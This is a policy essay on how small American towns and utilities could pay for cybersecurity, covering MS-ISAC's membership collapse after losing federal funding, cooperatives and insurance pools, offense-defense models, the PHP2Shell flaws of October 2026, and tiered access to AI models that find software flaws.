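States can run tools closer to the towns that use them. In 2021, the Texas legislature authorized regional security operations centers at public universities. The first opened at Angelo State University in West Texas. The University of Texas campuses in Austin and the Rio Grande Valley were chosen for two more. Students work alongside professional staff at the centers, which offer monitoring and help with incidents to local governments and school districts.

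Students paid $18 an hour could staff one monitoring seat around the clock for about $157,000 a year, compared with about $600,000 for professional analysts. The students would need supervision, and most would leave when they graduated, so a center couldn't save money by replacing all its professionals. Some graduates might take jobs with the towns they had protected, which would ease the staff shortage.

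A regional center can also send somebody by car. That is a big advantage over a scanner in Washington, but it means the cost again rises with each public body served, since an analyst can visit only one plant at a time. The centers don't appear to have published how many intrusions they have stopped or how quickly. Texas could find out with the staged break-ins that its water pilot already offers.

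### Should a town let the government in?

Some towns will worry about surveillance. An outside scan collects little that a stranger couldn't see, but a protective DNS service receives the name of every website that people on the network visit. At a public library, that could show that a reader visited the website of a divorce lawyer or an abortion clinic. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which moved some of the agency's staff to immigration work in 2025, according to Axios. A city that disagrees with federal immigration policy might not want to send its records to that department.

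The service doesn't need most of this information. It can delete ordinary requests immediately and keep only the blocked ones, and a library can leave its public Wi-Fi out of the service. Congress could restrict the records to security uses, and a state or a contractor could hold them instead of a federal agency. These safeguards would satisfy some towns but not others, which is a good reason to keep the service voluntary. Scanning needs fewer safeguards and could cover every public body by default.

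Slow purchasing is a more serious problem for AI than for older tools. The FCC's school pilot took more than a year to make its first awards, and a model chosen a year ago is already out of date. Agencies can reduce the damage by paying for a result, such as confirmed flaws with working patches, and letting the contractor change models when a better one appears. DARPA's contest did roughly this by setting the tasks and letting teams choose their methods. If Congress approves Gottheimer's proposed CISA pilot, the same kind of contract would keep CISA from being tied to one model until 2031.

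A new government can also close a tool that towns have come to rely on, and CISA's recent history makes this a serious objection. CISA ended its six assessments suddenly and without a replacement, as Healey complains. The NCSC, by contrast, published its principles in August 2024 and closed the two tools 19 months later, on a date that councils knew in advance. A law can't guarantee funding forever, but Congress could require a year's notice and a plan for who takes over. Towns can also be careful about what they entrust to a free federal service. Losing scans for a month would leave a utility's defenses slightly more out of date, while losing its only overnight monitoring could give an intruder the network until morning.

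The last objection is that scanners report flaws that nobody fixes. This is partly true, since about half of the devices CISA warned about in 2023 stayed exposed. But the warnings were cheap to send and probably led to hundreds of repairs. Britain's service goes further by giving specific instructions and following each case to the end.

A government that wanted more repairs could hire a team to guide technicians through them by phone. Eighty people at $120,000 each would cost $9.6 million a year, twice as much as the national scanner. If each spent 1,500 hours a year on calls and needed an hour per flaw, the team could handle 120,000 repairs a year. Phone guidance would work for a default password or an exposed login page. If a controller has to stop during an update, the technician would still need a second person at the plant.

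## Can small public bodies pool their own money?

Public bodies that don't want to wait for a company or for Congress can form a cooperative and split the cost of defense among themselves. A security cooperative usually shares warnings, a watch center, purchasing and experts. Warnings are the cheapest to share, because once the cooperative has described an unfamiliar attack on one member, sending the alert to all the others costs almost nothing. A watch center is expensive, but costs each member little if enough of them share it. Members that buy together can get lower prices than a village could get alone. Experts are the hardest to share, because an analyst who is helping one town recover can't help another at the same time.

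MS-ISAC, the American cooperative for state and local bodies, offers all of these. Its fee covers threat analysis, an operations center that helps with incidents, security assessments, online forums and protective DNS, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Monitoring office computers costs extra. In an August 2025 letter to Congress, associations of mayors, cities, counties, sheriffs and state technology officers credited MS-ISAC with detecting more than 43,000 potential attacks the year before. That is between two and three per member, though some may have been false alarms.

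A cooperative that charges a fee also has to give public bodies a reason to pay it. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* (2025) states that non-members can still read security advisories, but typically up to 72 hours after members, and finished intelligence reports about two weeks late. Since an AI-assisted break-in may take only hours, an alert that arrives three days late is much less useful. The delay gives towns a reason to join, but it also withholds timely warnings from those that don't, even though sharing them would cost almost nothing.

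### How a fee can empty a cooperative

Suppose 1,000 towns share a watch center that costs $1 million a year, however many of them belong. A quarter of the towns think membership is worth $3,500 a year, a quarter $1,800, a quarter $1,200 and a quarter $800. Together they value the center at about $1.8 million a year, well above its cost, but it collapses if they split that cost equally.

| Round | Members | Equal fee | Who leaves |
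|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $1,000 | The 250 that value membership at $800 |
| 2 | 750 | $1,333 | The 250 that value it at $1,200 |
| 3 | 500 | $2,000 | The 250 that value it at $1,800 |
| 4 | 250 | $4,000 | The last 250, which value it at $3,500 |

Fees of $2,000, $1,000, $600 and $400 would raise the same $1 million, and every town would pay less than it thinks membership is worth. But it is hard to find out how much each town values membership, since every town has a reason to understate it.

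A town may put a low value on membership because it has no money, in which case a discount will keep it as a member. It may also do so because it doesn't think it needs the service. Unless the town is right about that, it has to be persuaded that the service is necessary.

MS-ISAC uses members' budgets as a rough guide to what they can pay. Its five price tiers run from $1,495 a year for bodies with budgets under $25 million to $29,995 for those with more than $1 billion. This makes the pool less likely to collapse, but the lowest tier is very wide. A village with a budget of $500,000 pays 0.3% of it, while a county with a budget of $1 billion pays 0.003%.

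### The end of free membership

For about two decades, federal money let MS-ISAC offer free membership. The Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states' access to critical cyber resources* notes that members' dues fund similar centers in other industries, and that the federal government paid for this one because local governments can't raise their rates to cover cybersecurity. That reason is fair for a library but too simple for a water utility, which can raise its rates.

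At the start of 2025, the Center for Internet Security, MS-ISAC's parent, had a funding agreement with the Department of Homeland Security worth $48.5 million a year. In February the department withdrew about $1 million, which effectively closed a group for election offices, and in March it withdrew another $10 million. It called the canceled work redundant. The center's head, John Gilligan, told Cybersecurity Dive that the decision came from a rushed spending review that relied on AI, and that CISA never answered his rebuttal. The center began spending about $1 million a month of its own money to keep services running, and introduced fees in June. The federal agreement expired on September 30, and the lowest fee rose by $500 to $1,495.

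Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) gives the most complete count of what followed the funding loss. Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026) and the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) add earlier and later figures.

| Date | Membership |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories |
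| Start of October 2025 | About 2,000 local governments signed up to pay |
| February 2026 | About 3,000 single organizations; 24 states and territories paid up or close to it, eight of them for state agencies only |
| Mid-June 2026 | 5,618 members: 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 single local bodies, and 2,895 bodies enrolled through their states |
| Early November 2026 | 16 states with statewide memberships, one more than in June |

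MS-ISAC therefore lost 70% of its members in less than nine months. This is an imperfect natural experiment. The price rose for everyone at once, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the service, but many states had already passed their budgets for the year, and in August 2025 the department barred them from paying the fee with federal cybersecurity grants. Some of the fall is due to this bad timing.

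The center hoped more states would join when their new budgets took effect in July 2026. By November, the number of statewide memberships had risen by one. Other states may have joined only for their own agencies, which wouldn't help their towns.

Few local bodies paid for themselves. If all the subsidized members are among the 2,700 single members, about 2,450 paid a full fee, or 13% of the local bodies that belonged when membership was free. The share would probably have been higher if some towns hadn't had a state to pay for them. In 2025, many local governments told MS-ISAC they were waiting to see what their state would choose. Robert Beach, the technology officer from Cocoa, Florida, who also sits on MS-ISAC's executive committee, urged them not to wait, since they could get a refund if their state joined later.

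The number may soon fall again. Bodies that signed up before September 2025 got 18 months for the price of 12, so their first terms end between late December 2026 and the end of February 2027. Most of them have never had to decide whether to pay a second time. They also have one less reason to renew, because members with federally funded protection on their computers were promised it only until September 30, 2026.

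### Washington, Kentucky and the smallest towns

Washington State left because of a budget deficit. Its technology agency told Cybersecurity Dive that nearly 500 local bodies lost "a shared operating picture" of the threats around them as a result. Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programs and deciding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment".

These are the two reasons for leaving in the example above, lack of money and lack of perceived need. Kentucky may well be right about its state agencies, which have their own security programs. But a village in Kentucky has no such program, and it lost the chance to enroll for free because of a decision that suited the state government. Colorado and Michigan also left. Virginia scaled down its agreement, and Connecticut is paying but isn't sure it can continue.

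Without a breakdown of the old membership by budget, nobody outside the center can tell whether the poorest towns left first. Beach expected them to. John Matelski of the National Association of Counties doesn't think size is the issue, because larger counties have more money but also more to spend it on.

In June, the lowest price tier had 1,592 members, and 254 of them (16%) had free or discounted membership. A town in this tier that can't afford the fee can apply for a free first year, but it will have the same problem in the second year.

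The center could afford to let every small town join free, because it would lose little in fees. Even if the other 1,338 members all pay the full $1,495, their fees bring in only $2 million a year, or about 4% of what the federal agreement was worth. The added staff time would cost more than the lost fees, since some of the new members would call for help after an attack. Sending them alerts and blocking malicious sites for them would cost little. The best objection is that towns with budgets of $26 million would then demand the same terms.

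By June, thousands of former members had neither canceled nor paid, and the center was still serving them. It then began removing them, starting with those that used few of its services. It has also promised a free tier, MS-ISAC Connect, which according to Route Fifty would let any public body attend events, talk to its peers and get any data the center generates. If that data includes prompt alerts, the free tier would help the towns that left but give those that stayed less reason to pay.

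### 28,000 covered, 2,895 enrolled

The Center for Internet Security describes the same year as a success, writing that statewide memberships now cover close to 28,000 eligible organizations, "far surpassing" its old peak of just over 19,000 members. This figure and the fall to 5,618 can both be correct because they count different things.

When a state buys a statewide membership, every public body in it may join at no charge, but each still has to sign up. Of the roughly 28,000 bodies eligible this way, 2,895, or about one in ten, had signed up by June. The old peak was also a count of bodies that had signed up, not of eligible bodies, which then included every local government in the country, about 90,000.

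Low enrollment also raises a state's cost per enrolled body. A statewide membership costs $850,000 a year for a state of 15 to 25 million people, or $400 to $900 per covered body by the center's figures. If only a tenth of those bodies enroll, the state pays $4,000 to $9,000 for each, several times what a small town would pay alone. Compared with the lowest fee for a single membership, the state needs about 570 enrolled bodies to break even. A state with fewer than a million people pays $175,000 and needs about 117. The 15 states had enrolled an average of 193 bodies each.

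This is more a reason to enroll towns than a reason not to buy. A state could sign up every public body whose address it has and let them opt out, or send someone to do the setup during a visit that is already planned.

Enrollment doesn't prove use of the service, either. It didn't when membership was free, since many members evidently used little of what the center offered. A village that never opened an alert lost nothing when it left. The 70% fall in membership therefore overstates the loss of protection, though nobody has published an estimate of the difference.

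### What happened to the shared data

A warning center depends on public bodies to report attacks as well as read its alerts. If fewer bodies report attacks, the alerts may get worse for those that remain, and more may leave. Gilligan acknowledged this risk in 2025.

So far it hasn't happened on a large scale. In June 2026 MS-ISAC was still collecting data from about 400,000 computers with its security software, thousands of users of its protective DNS service, and nearly 1,100 network sensors. All three numbers had fallen only slightly, while membership had fallen by more than two-thirds.

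The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* (CTI stands for cyber threat intelligence) helps explain the difference. Only about 200 of the sensors were federally funded, and members had bought the rest. Most of the data therefore comes from bodies that could already afford equipment, and they were the most likely to stay. The center also says it had dropped several poor sources, some of them federal, that supplied over 35% of the data it took in. Less than 2% of the data from those sources was unique and fit to share.

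The center concludes that the cuts had little overall effect on its intelligence and improved it in some respects. It concedes that staff cuts hurt the work at first but says automation and fewer requests from federal agencies made up for this. The center sells memberships, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the sensor counts support part of it.

They don't show whether the center can no longer detect attacks in particular places. If attackers try a new method on rural school districts first, and few of those districts still belong, the alert will come later than it used to. The federal government may be affected too. Beach says that more than 90% of the state and local threat intelligence CISA distributes comes from MS-ISAC.

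The towns that left the cooperative have lost more than it has. Its alerts are about as good as before, but far fewer small bodies receive them in time.

### A bill, and a rule about bundles

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill in June that would make MS-ISAC membership free again. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (2026) would give MS-ISAC $50 million a year from fiscal 2027, about what the old agreement was worth. In return, MS-ISAC would have to admit every state and local body that applies, and prioritize recruiting those with no security staff or little money. CISA would have 60 days to plan how to win back former members, and a year to report how many had returned.

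Unlike most of the bills that would help water utilities, this one appropriates the money itself, so Congress wouldn't have to vote again to fund it. But Warner introduced it without co-sponsors, and there is no sign that the Senate's homeland security committee has acted on it since receiving it on June 8. Like the other unfinished bills, it will expire in January.

Free membership would bring many towns back to MS-ISAC, but most of those that have never joined would still stay out. At its peak, after two decades of free membership, MS-ISAC had about one member for every five local governments, so the bill's recruiting duties may matter as much as its funding.

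The rule on federal grants has changed twice since August 2025. The first version hurt states such as North Dakota, where an official hoped to use a grant to buy membership in the center for the whole state, according to StateScoop. At the center's prices, that would have cost $175,000, less than a fifth of the minimum award for fiscal 2025.

On June 16, 2026, FEMA announced in a bulletin that public bodies could use state and local cyber grants to buy individual services from MS-ISAC, but not to pay a membership fee that bundles several together. FEMA couldn't tell how much of the fee paid for each service, according to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*. Auditors need some way to tell whether a price is reasonable, but when most of the cost is fixed, an alert has no separate cost per town to itemize.

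Under the June rule, the example utility would also have needed $1,495 of its own money for membership before it could spend a grant on $1,800 of monitoring, because the center sells its extra services only to members. The Center for Internet Security promised in *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026) to look for a way around the restriction, and by mid-October it was announcing that grants could also pay for membership. The change helps only states with grant money left over.

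The same bulletin dropped a requirement that grant recipients complete a yearly self-assessment of their security. This saves towns some paperwork, but it also weakens the main survey of local cybersecurity, the source of the finding that 73% of public bodies lack funding.

### The cooperative as a channel for AI

A cooperative could also put AI companies in touch with small towns they don't know. MS-ISAC already has the towns' addresses and some of their trust. OpenAI and MS-ISAC began a pilot to test this on September 3, the day OpenAI announced its $1 billion pledge.

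According to the Center for Internet Security, the pilot's participants are public bodies and critical infrastructure operators that vary in size, region and skill. They use OpenAI's models to find, confirm and rank flaws, and to "support" repairs. The pilot ties this work to the center's published list of basic security measures, which should keep a small utility's attention on passwords and exposed controllers. When the pilot ends, the center will publish guidance and recommendations for everyone else.

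The center has not named the participants and had published no results by early December. Because the participants vary in size, the results could be unusually useful if the center reports them by size instead of as a single average. A county with three analysts and a village with one clerk would be using the same tool, so the difference in how many flaws they fixed would show how much of the benefit depends on staff.

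A cooperative could get more out of each finding than a town spending $1,000 on model use alone. If a model finds an unsafe default setting in one utility's billing program, the cooperative can tell every other member that uses the program and press the vendor for a fix on behalf of them all.

But MS-ISAC is short of people too. It cut staff after it lost its funding, and new members now get a self-guided website tour instead of a welcome session with an employee. That may be enough to introduce an alert service, but a technician who has never used an AI agent will need somebody to talk to before letting one examine a water plant. MS-ISAC can also pass AI on only to bodies that are still members.

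### A Dutch service that every municipality joined

The Netherlands avoided the problem of members leaving by organizing its service through an association that all its municipalities already belonged to. The Association of Netherlands Municipalities started the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, or information security service, in 2013. The service warns municipalities of new flaws, helps them during incidents, and advises them on a common security standard. Municipalities pay for it through a joint fund, contribute according to their population, and vote together on the fund's budget.

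This arrangement would have prevented the first round of departures in the example with 1,000 towns. No council has to decide each year whether a warning service is worth $1,495, and small municipalities pay less in total than large ones. But municipalities give up some freedom, because one that agreed with Kentucky would have to win a vote instead of just not renewing.

Shared warnings didn't protect everyone. In 2020 criminals crippled the systems of Hof van Twente, a municipality of about 35,000 people, after getting in through an account with the password Welkom2020 ("welcome 2020"). As near Aliquippa, protection depended on someone local choosing a better password.

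Individual American states could copy the Dutch financing more easily than the United States as a whole could. The Netherlands has about 340 municipalities, averaging more than 50,000 people each, and most can employ someone to read a warning and act on it. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, many of them tiny. A state association of towns or rural water systems could add the cost of a security service to its existing dues if its members voted for it.

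### Insurance pools that pay for prevention

Many American towns already pool money to insure one another against lawsuits, accidents and storms. The towns own these risk pools, which pay claims out of members' contributions. Some pools now cover cyberattacks. In New Jersey, a group of pools set up a separate cyber fund in 2023. Members that meet the fund's security standards, such as those for backups, staff training and safer logins, pay less of the cost of an attack themselves.

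A pool has a financial reason to pay for defense because it pays for the damage. Suppose 500 towns insure each other in full, and each has a 10% chance a year of an attack that costs it $500,000. The pool can expect $25 million in claims a year, or $50,000 per town. Spending $5,000 per town a year on prevention would save the pool money if it lowered the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. Lowering it from 10% to 8% would cost $2.5 million and save $5 million in claims.

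That $2.5 million would pay for about 20 technicians at $120,000 each. If each worked 1,600 hours a year, every town would get about 64 hours, enough to fix ten flaws. Towns would pay the money every year as part of their existing insurance bill, so a council could avoid it only by giving up its insurance.

A pool still counts only the losses it insures when it decides how much protection to buy. In the earlier example, an attack on the town would cost patients and businesses elsewhere $1.5 million. The pool has no reason to spend money preventing that loss, so it will buy less protection than everyone affected would collectively want.

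Lower deductibles can also favor the public bodies that need the least help. A county with analysts will meet the standards and get the lower deductible, while a village with no technician will fail them and pay more after an attack, when it can least afford to. The pool could avoid this by sending the village a technician first and raising its deductible only if it then refused the repairs.

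## Which ways of paying help defenders more than attackers?

Money meant for defense can also help attackers if it pays for finding flaws rather than fixing them. For example, an insurance pool that buys a village an AI scanner is paying for a list of flaws, which an attacker who obtained it could use as well as a technician could. If the pool sends a technician instead, it pays for repairs.

The offense-defense balance is how hard attacking is compared with defending. Scholars of war often express it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, defenders have the advantage. AI makes the balance hard to predict in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders can use the same models to find flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that working out which side is ahead is probably not very useful.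 Either way, the goal is to push the balance further toward defense.

### When both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model, a program has N flaws. Attackers make an effort A and defenders an effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw. On average, the number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is:

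min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose the program has ten flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each side finds one flaw, they probably find different ones, and attackers know of 0.9 flaws, on average, that defenders have missed. If each finds five, the average is 2.5. If each finds all ten, it is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is of little use because an army can go around it, so finishing the wall more than doubles its value.

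The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. But new versions of a program bring new flaws, which makes it harder for defenders to catch up. If both sides use similar AI systems, though, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors defenders. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, sees signs that defenders may be gaining momentum, especially in software security.

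Small public bodies may see little of this gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants the flaws patched as a single defender and count a flaw as closed once that defender finds it. But in a town, the flaw stays open until somebody installs the fix. To account for this delay, the table multiplies the defenders' discoveries in their formula by the share of fixes the town has installed.

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Usable flaws if the town installs every fix | If it installs half | If it installs a fifth |
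|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.72 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

More searching by both sides eventually helps a town only if it installs more than half of its fixes. If the town installs half or fewer, attackers keep gaining until they have found every flaw. If it installs every fix, attackers do best when each side has found five flaws. After that, more searching helps the town.

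Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, raise a related objection about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They doubt that these organizations will invest more in defense before an attack hurts them, although the usual theory assumes that defenders invest more as a threat grows. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The survey covered businesses rather than councils, but a town with one technician is unlikely to do much better.

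### How long a town stays exposed

A flaw's exposed period runs from the day attackers can find or use it to the day somebody installs the fix. AI can lengthen this period by letting attackers start sooner and by giving technicians more fixes to install.

Suppose vendors release five fixes on day 0, and attackers learn of the flaws from the fixes. Murphy and Stone cite research in which experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. The technician has five spare hours a week and needs six hours per fix, so the last fix goes in on day 42.

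| Case | Attackers can use the flaws | Technician installs the last fix | Longest exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixes, and attackers need three weeks | Day 21 | Day 42 | 21 days |
| Five fixes, and AI lets attackers finish in a day | Day 1 | Day 42 | 41 days |
| Ten fixes, because AI also finds more flaws | Day 1 | Day 84 | 83 days |
| Ten fixes, and AI halves the work on each | Day 1 | Day 42 | 41 days |
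| Ten fixes that install themselves within a day | Day 1 | Day 1 | None |

Finding vulnerabilities faster without installing fixes faster quadruples the longest period of exposure. A tool that halves the technician's work only offsets the effect of the extra fixes. Installing fixes automatically removes the problem, but mostly for office computers.

Looking for flaws can still help defenders, depending on how likely attackers are to find the same flaws on their own. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla, whose work Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, argued that attackers had rarely found the flaws that defenders found. If that were still true, it would be safer to leave many flaws alone, because publishing a fix tells attackers about a flaw they would otherwise have missed. AI weakens the argument, since attackers can now run similar models on the same code. The flaws will probably become known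 anyway, and a funder has more influence over how quickly towns install the fixes.

The technician can also end the exposed period without a fix by taking the machine off the internet. If that is impossible, monitoring can limit the harm. In a mathematical model, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of a breach depends heavily on how fast defenders detect an intruder compared with how fast the intruder gets past each defense. A small gain in the defenders' relative speed can offset a very large increase in the number of attacks. A town can also slow attackers down at little cost by locking accounts, limiting data transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

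### Ten days in October

Two serious flaws that became public in October 2026 showed how uneven exposed periods can be. They were in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and were more than a decade old (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but these stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. A small team of maintainers knew of the problem, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

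In 2026 a team called Calif, working with AI, showed that attackers could use the flaws. Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, and the two worked with others for months to get fixes to the largest web hosts before telling the public.

Word of the two flaws, which the researchers named PHP2Shell, then leaked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a scramble in which some organizations shut down their websites as a precaution. Whittaker writes that the embargo "largely held". Both accounts can be true if most of the big hosts had their fixes before the leak.

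The public patches came out on October 21. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports. That may be true, but the first known attempt to exploit them still came before most users could get the fix, on October 17 according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The exposed period, counted from that day, varied widely.

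| Who runs the website | Fix installed | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|
| Large host that got the fix early | Before October 17 (assumption) | None |
| Town that patched on the day of release | October 21 | 4 days |
| Town whose technician needed six weeks | December 2 | 46 days |
| Town with PHP version 8.1 or older | No official fix exists | Until it upgrades or disconnects the server |

The last row comes from Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which lists fixed releases only for version 8.2 and later, so a town with its own old server had to find money for an upgrade. A town that paid a large host to run its website may have been safe before its clerk heard of the problem.

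InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Sanabria, a security practitioner, pointed out that PHP is also inside old routers, storage devices and many other products with a web page for their settings. A technician without a list of the organization's software and devices wouldn't know which ones to check.

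On October 22 Arghire reported that "mass activity" had begun shortly after the patches came out. By October 26 no wave of successful break-ins had come to light (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*), and the evidence Sanabria had seen came from decoy servers. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. That is still far from the mass break-ins many had feared, but small public bodies also rely on firewalls and may not know which software is inside them.

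In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The lack of mass break-ins is only weak evidence that the response was excessive or that the early fixes worked, because the flaws were also unusually hard to exploit. Whittaker says "we got lucky" and wrote at the end of October that much of the internet was still unpatched.

The case also supports paying the people who maintain shared software. Fixing the flaws in 2024 would have taken a few developers some time, and most towns would have received the fix in an ordinary update long before anyone knew how to exploit the flaws. According to Whittaker, the foundation says it gets more bug reports than it used to but has about the same number of contributors. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team funded by a grant from Alpha-Omega, which supports open-source security.

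### Giving defenders a head start

The big web hosts received their fixes before the public did. Differential access applies the same idea to AI models. A developer gives defenders a capability earlier, more cheaply or in a stronger form than attackers can get it.

The developer should restrict access more tightly the more dangerous the model is. It can promote a model with modest hacking skills to everyone, since attackers gain little from it. It can offer a more capable model only to users whose identity it has checked, with different features for different groups. It can limit the most dangerous model to a few defenders, who may have to work in a closed environment.

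Small public bodies fit badly into this scheme. A water plant's importance to its town is a reason to give it early access, but it may have nobody who can use the model or keep the login safe. The usual solution is to give access to organizations that already serve many such plants, such as managed service providers, security firms and equipment makers. A provider with good security can use one model to address both flaws and unsafe settings for hundreds of clients. The plant receives alerts or repairs without needing a login.

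Anthropic and OpenAI have both built programs of this kind, with different rules for who can join. The table gives the terms the companies announced between June and September 2026.

| Program | Who gets access | What they can use | What a small public body gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 200 organizations that meet its security requirements | Its restricted Mythos models, directly | Safer software from suppliers that take part |
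| Claude Security (Anthropic) | Business customers on its Enterprise plan | Mythos 5 scans of code they own, with suggested patches | Little, since it owns little code |
| Partners' security products (Anthropic) | Customers of those products | Alerts or patches that Mythos 5 produces in the background | The same, if its service provider uses such a product |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security teams that Anthropic has vetted | Other Claude models with fewer safeguards, and later Mythos models | Help from a vetted provider |
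| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Every verified government entity | A model for cyber defenders | Direct access at half price |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Verified defenders, on request | Advanced research, confirming that flaws are exploitable, and trial attacks | Help from a provider that has access |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No small town could meet that standard, though it makes sense for finding flaws in widely used code. OpenAI's rule for Daybreak Blue is much easier to meet. A village of 300 people qualifies by proving that it is a government, but it may have nobody to run the model.

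The arrangement with partners' products suits small bodies best. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that give users only a specific result, such as a patch, and don't let them ask the model for an attack. In August, Anthropic said this work was at an early stage.

The results so far show the same gap between finding and fixing. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos and rated 6,202 of the possible flaws as high or critical, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. By June, independent reviewers had checked 1,752 of these, or 28%, and confirmed more than 90% of those they checked. People could not check the findings as fast as the model produced them, and Anthropic calls human capacity the bottleneck.

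### How long a lead lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers get a similar model. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. These findings support keeping the model from attackers more than they support expecting it to transform defense, although defenders can also use its ability to exploit flaws to confirm which ones are dangerous.

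Anthropic's own estimate is similar. It wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, or December 2026 at the earliest, and that those companies might release them without safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in describing its model as ahead, but also in not promising a lead that might soon disappear.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The same capability also gets cheaper to use. At the average rate that Roodman and Bye measured, work that costs an attacker $1,000 would cost about $230 seven months later.

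In seven months, or about 30 weeks, the example technician has 150 spare hours, enough to fix 25 of the 40 flaws. If vendors take three months to release their patches, only about 17 weeks remain, and the technician has time to fix only 14. A full-time contractor could fix all 40 in six weeks. A funder that wants to use a lead should therefore pay for labor as soon as the lead begins.

Shorter leads hardly help. CyberScoop reports that President Trump signed an order in June setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models up to 30 days before release. Even if towns got the results on the first day of a review, the technician could install only three fixes before release.

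The head start may eventually stop mattering. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when a field nears its performance ceiling, a leader may have little advantage left, and safety then depends on whether the capability favors offense or defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that it favors defense when a program has few flaws left to find, but it still favors attackers when a town hasn't installed the fixes.

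### Comparing the four ways of paying

The ratings below are judgments based on how the existing programs work.

| Way of paying | Speed to the weakest bodies | Risk of misuse or leaks | Installed fixes or findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations on providers | Slow, because a law has to pass first | High if every town gets its own login; low for a levy or for product rules | A duty to supply tools pays for findings; a levy can pay for either; product rules make vendors write fixes |
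| Subsidized managed services | Weeks, once a state has signed the contract and enrolled the towns | Medium: few logins, but the firm holds many towns' lists of flaws | Mostly alerts and findings, unless the contract includes repairs |
| Tools run by government | Fast for scanning and for blocking malicious sites | Low for outside scans, though a central list of flaws needs protection | Findings, and some protection that needs no fix |
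| Cooperatives | Fast for members, slow for everyone else | Medium, for the same reason as managed services | Mostly warnings; fixes if the members share technicians |

A duty to supply AI tools does worst on these tests because it could create thousands of poorly guarded accounts and add to the backlog of uninstalled fixes. A levy avoids both problems if the fund pays for repairs, but a town would wait years for the money.

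Government tools are the quickest way to protect many bodies at once. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that policymakers should copy attackers, who can hit many victims with a single effort, by paying for defenses that each protect many organizations. A protective DNS service does this, and so does a web host that patches a thousand towns' websites in a night, but neither can update a controller inside a plant.

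A managed service that includes repairs has the best chance of shortening the time the weakest bodies are exposed, but the contract has to reward the right work. A firm paid for each flaw it reports will report as many as it can. Paying it $600 for each fix it installs, the cost of six hours' work, would give it a reason to complete repairs, but it might choose the easiest fixes and leave the controller for last.

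A funder could instead pay the firm for each exposed day it prevents. If a town normally takes 42 days to install a fix and the firm takes two, the firm has prevented 40 exposed days, and at $15 a day it would earn the same $600. The rate could be higher for machines that face the internet or run pumps. The funder should also pay the firm for disconnecting a machine that doesn't need to be online, since that ends the exposure just as well. An outside scan could verify some of the work, but somebody would have to inspect the rest.

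### Wide access or tight vetting?

People who want wide access argue that restrictions mainly hurt honest users. Criminals can wait a few months for an open model, steal an account or look for a less careful AI company, while a small security firm that follows the rules has no access. Vetting also favors organizations with lawyers and compliance staff. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, writing that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

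The PHP case gives some support to this side. PHP's maintainers had left the flaws unfixed for two years before outside researchers used AI to find out how dangerous the flaws were. If only the largest companies had been allowed to use capable models, attackers might have discovered the danger first.

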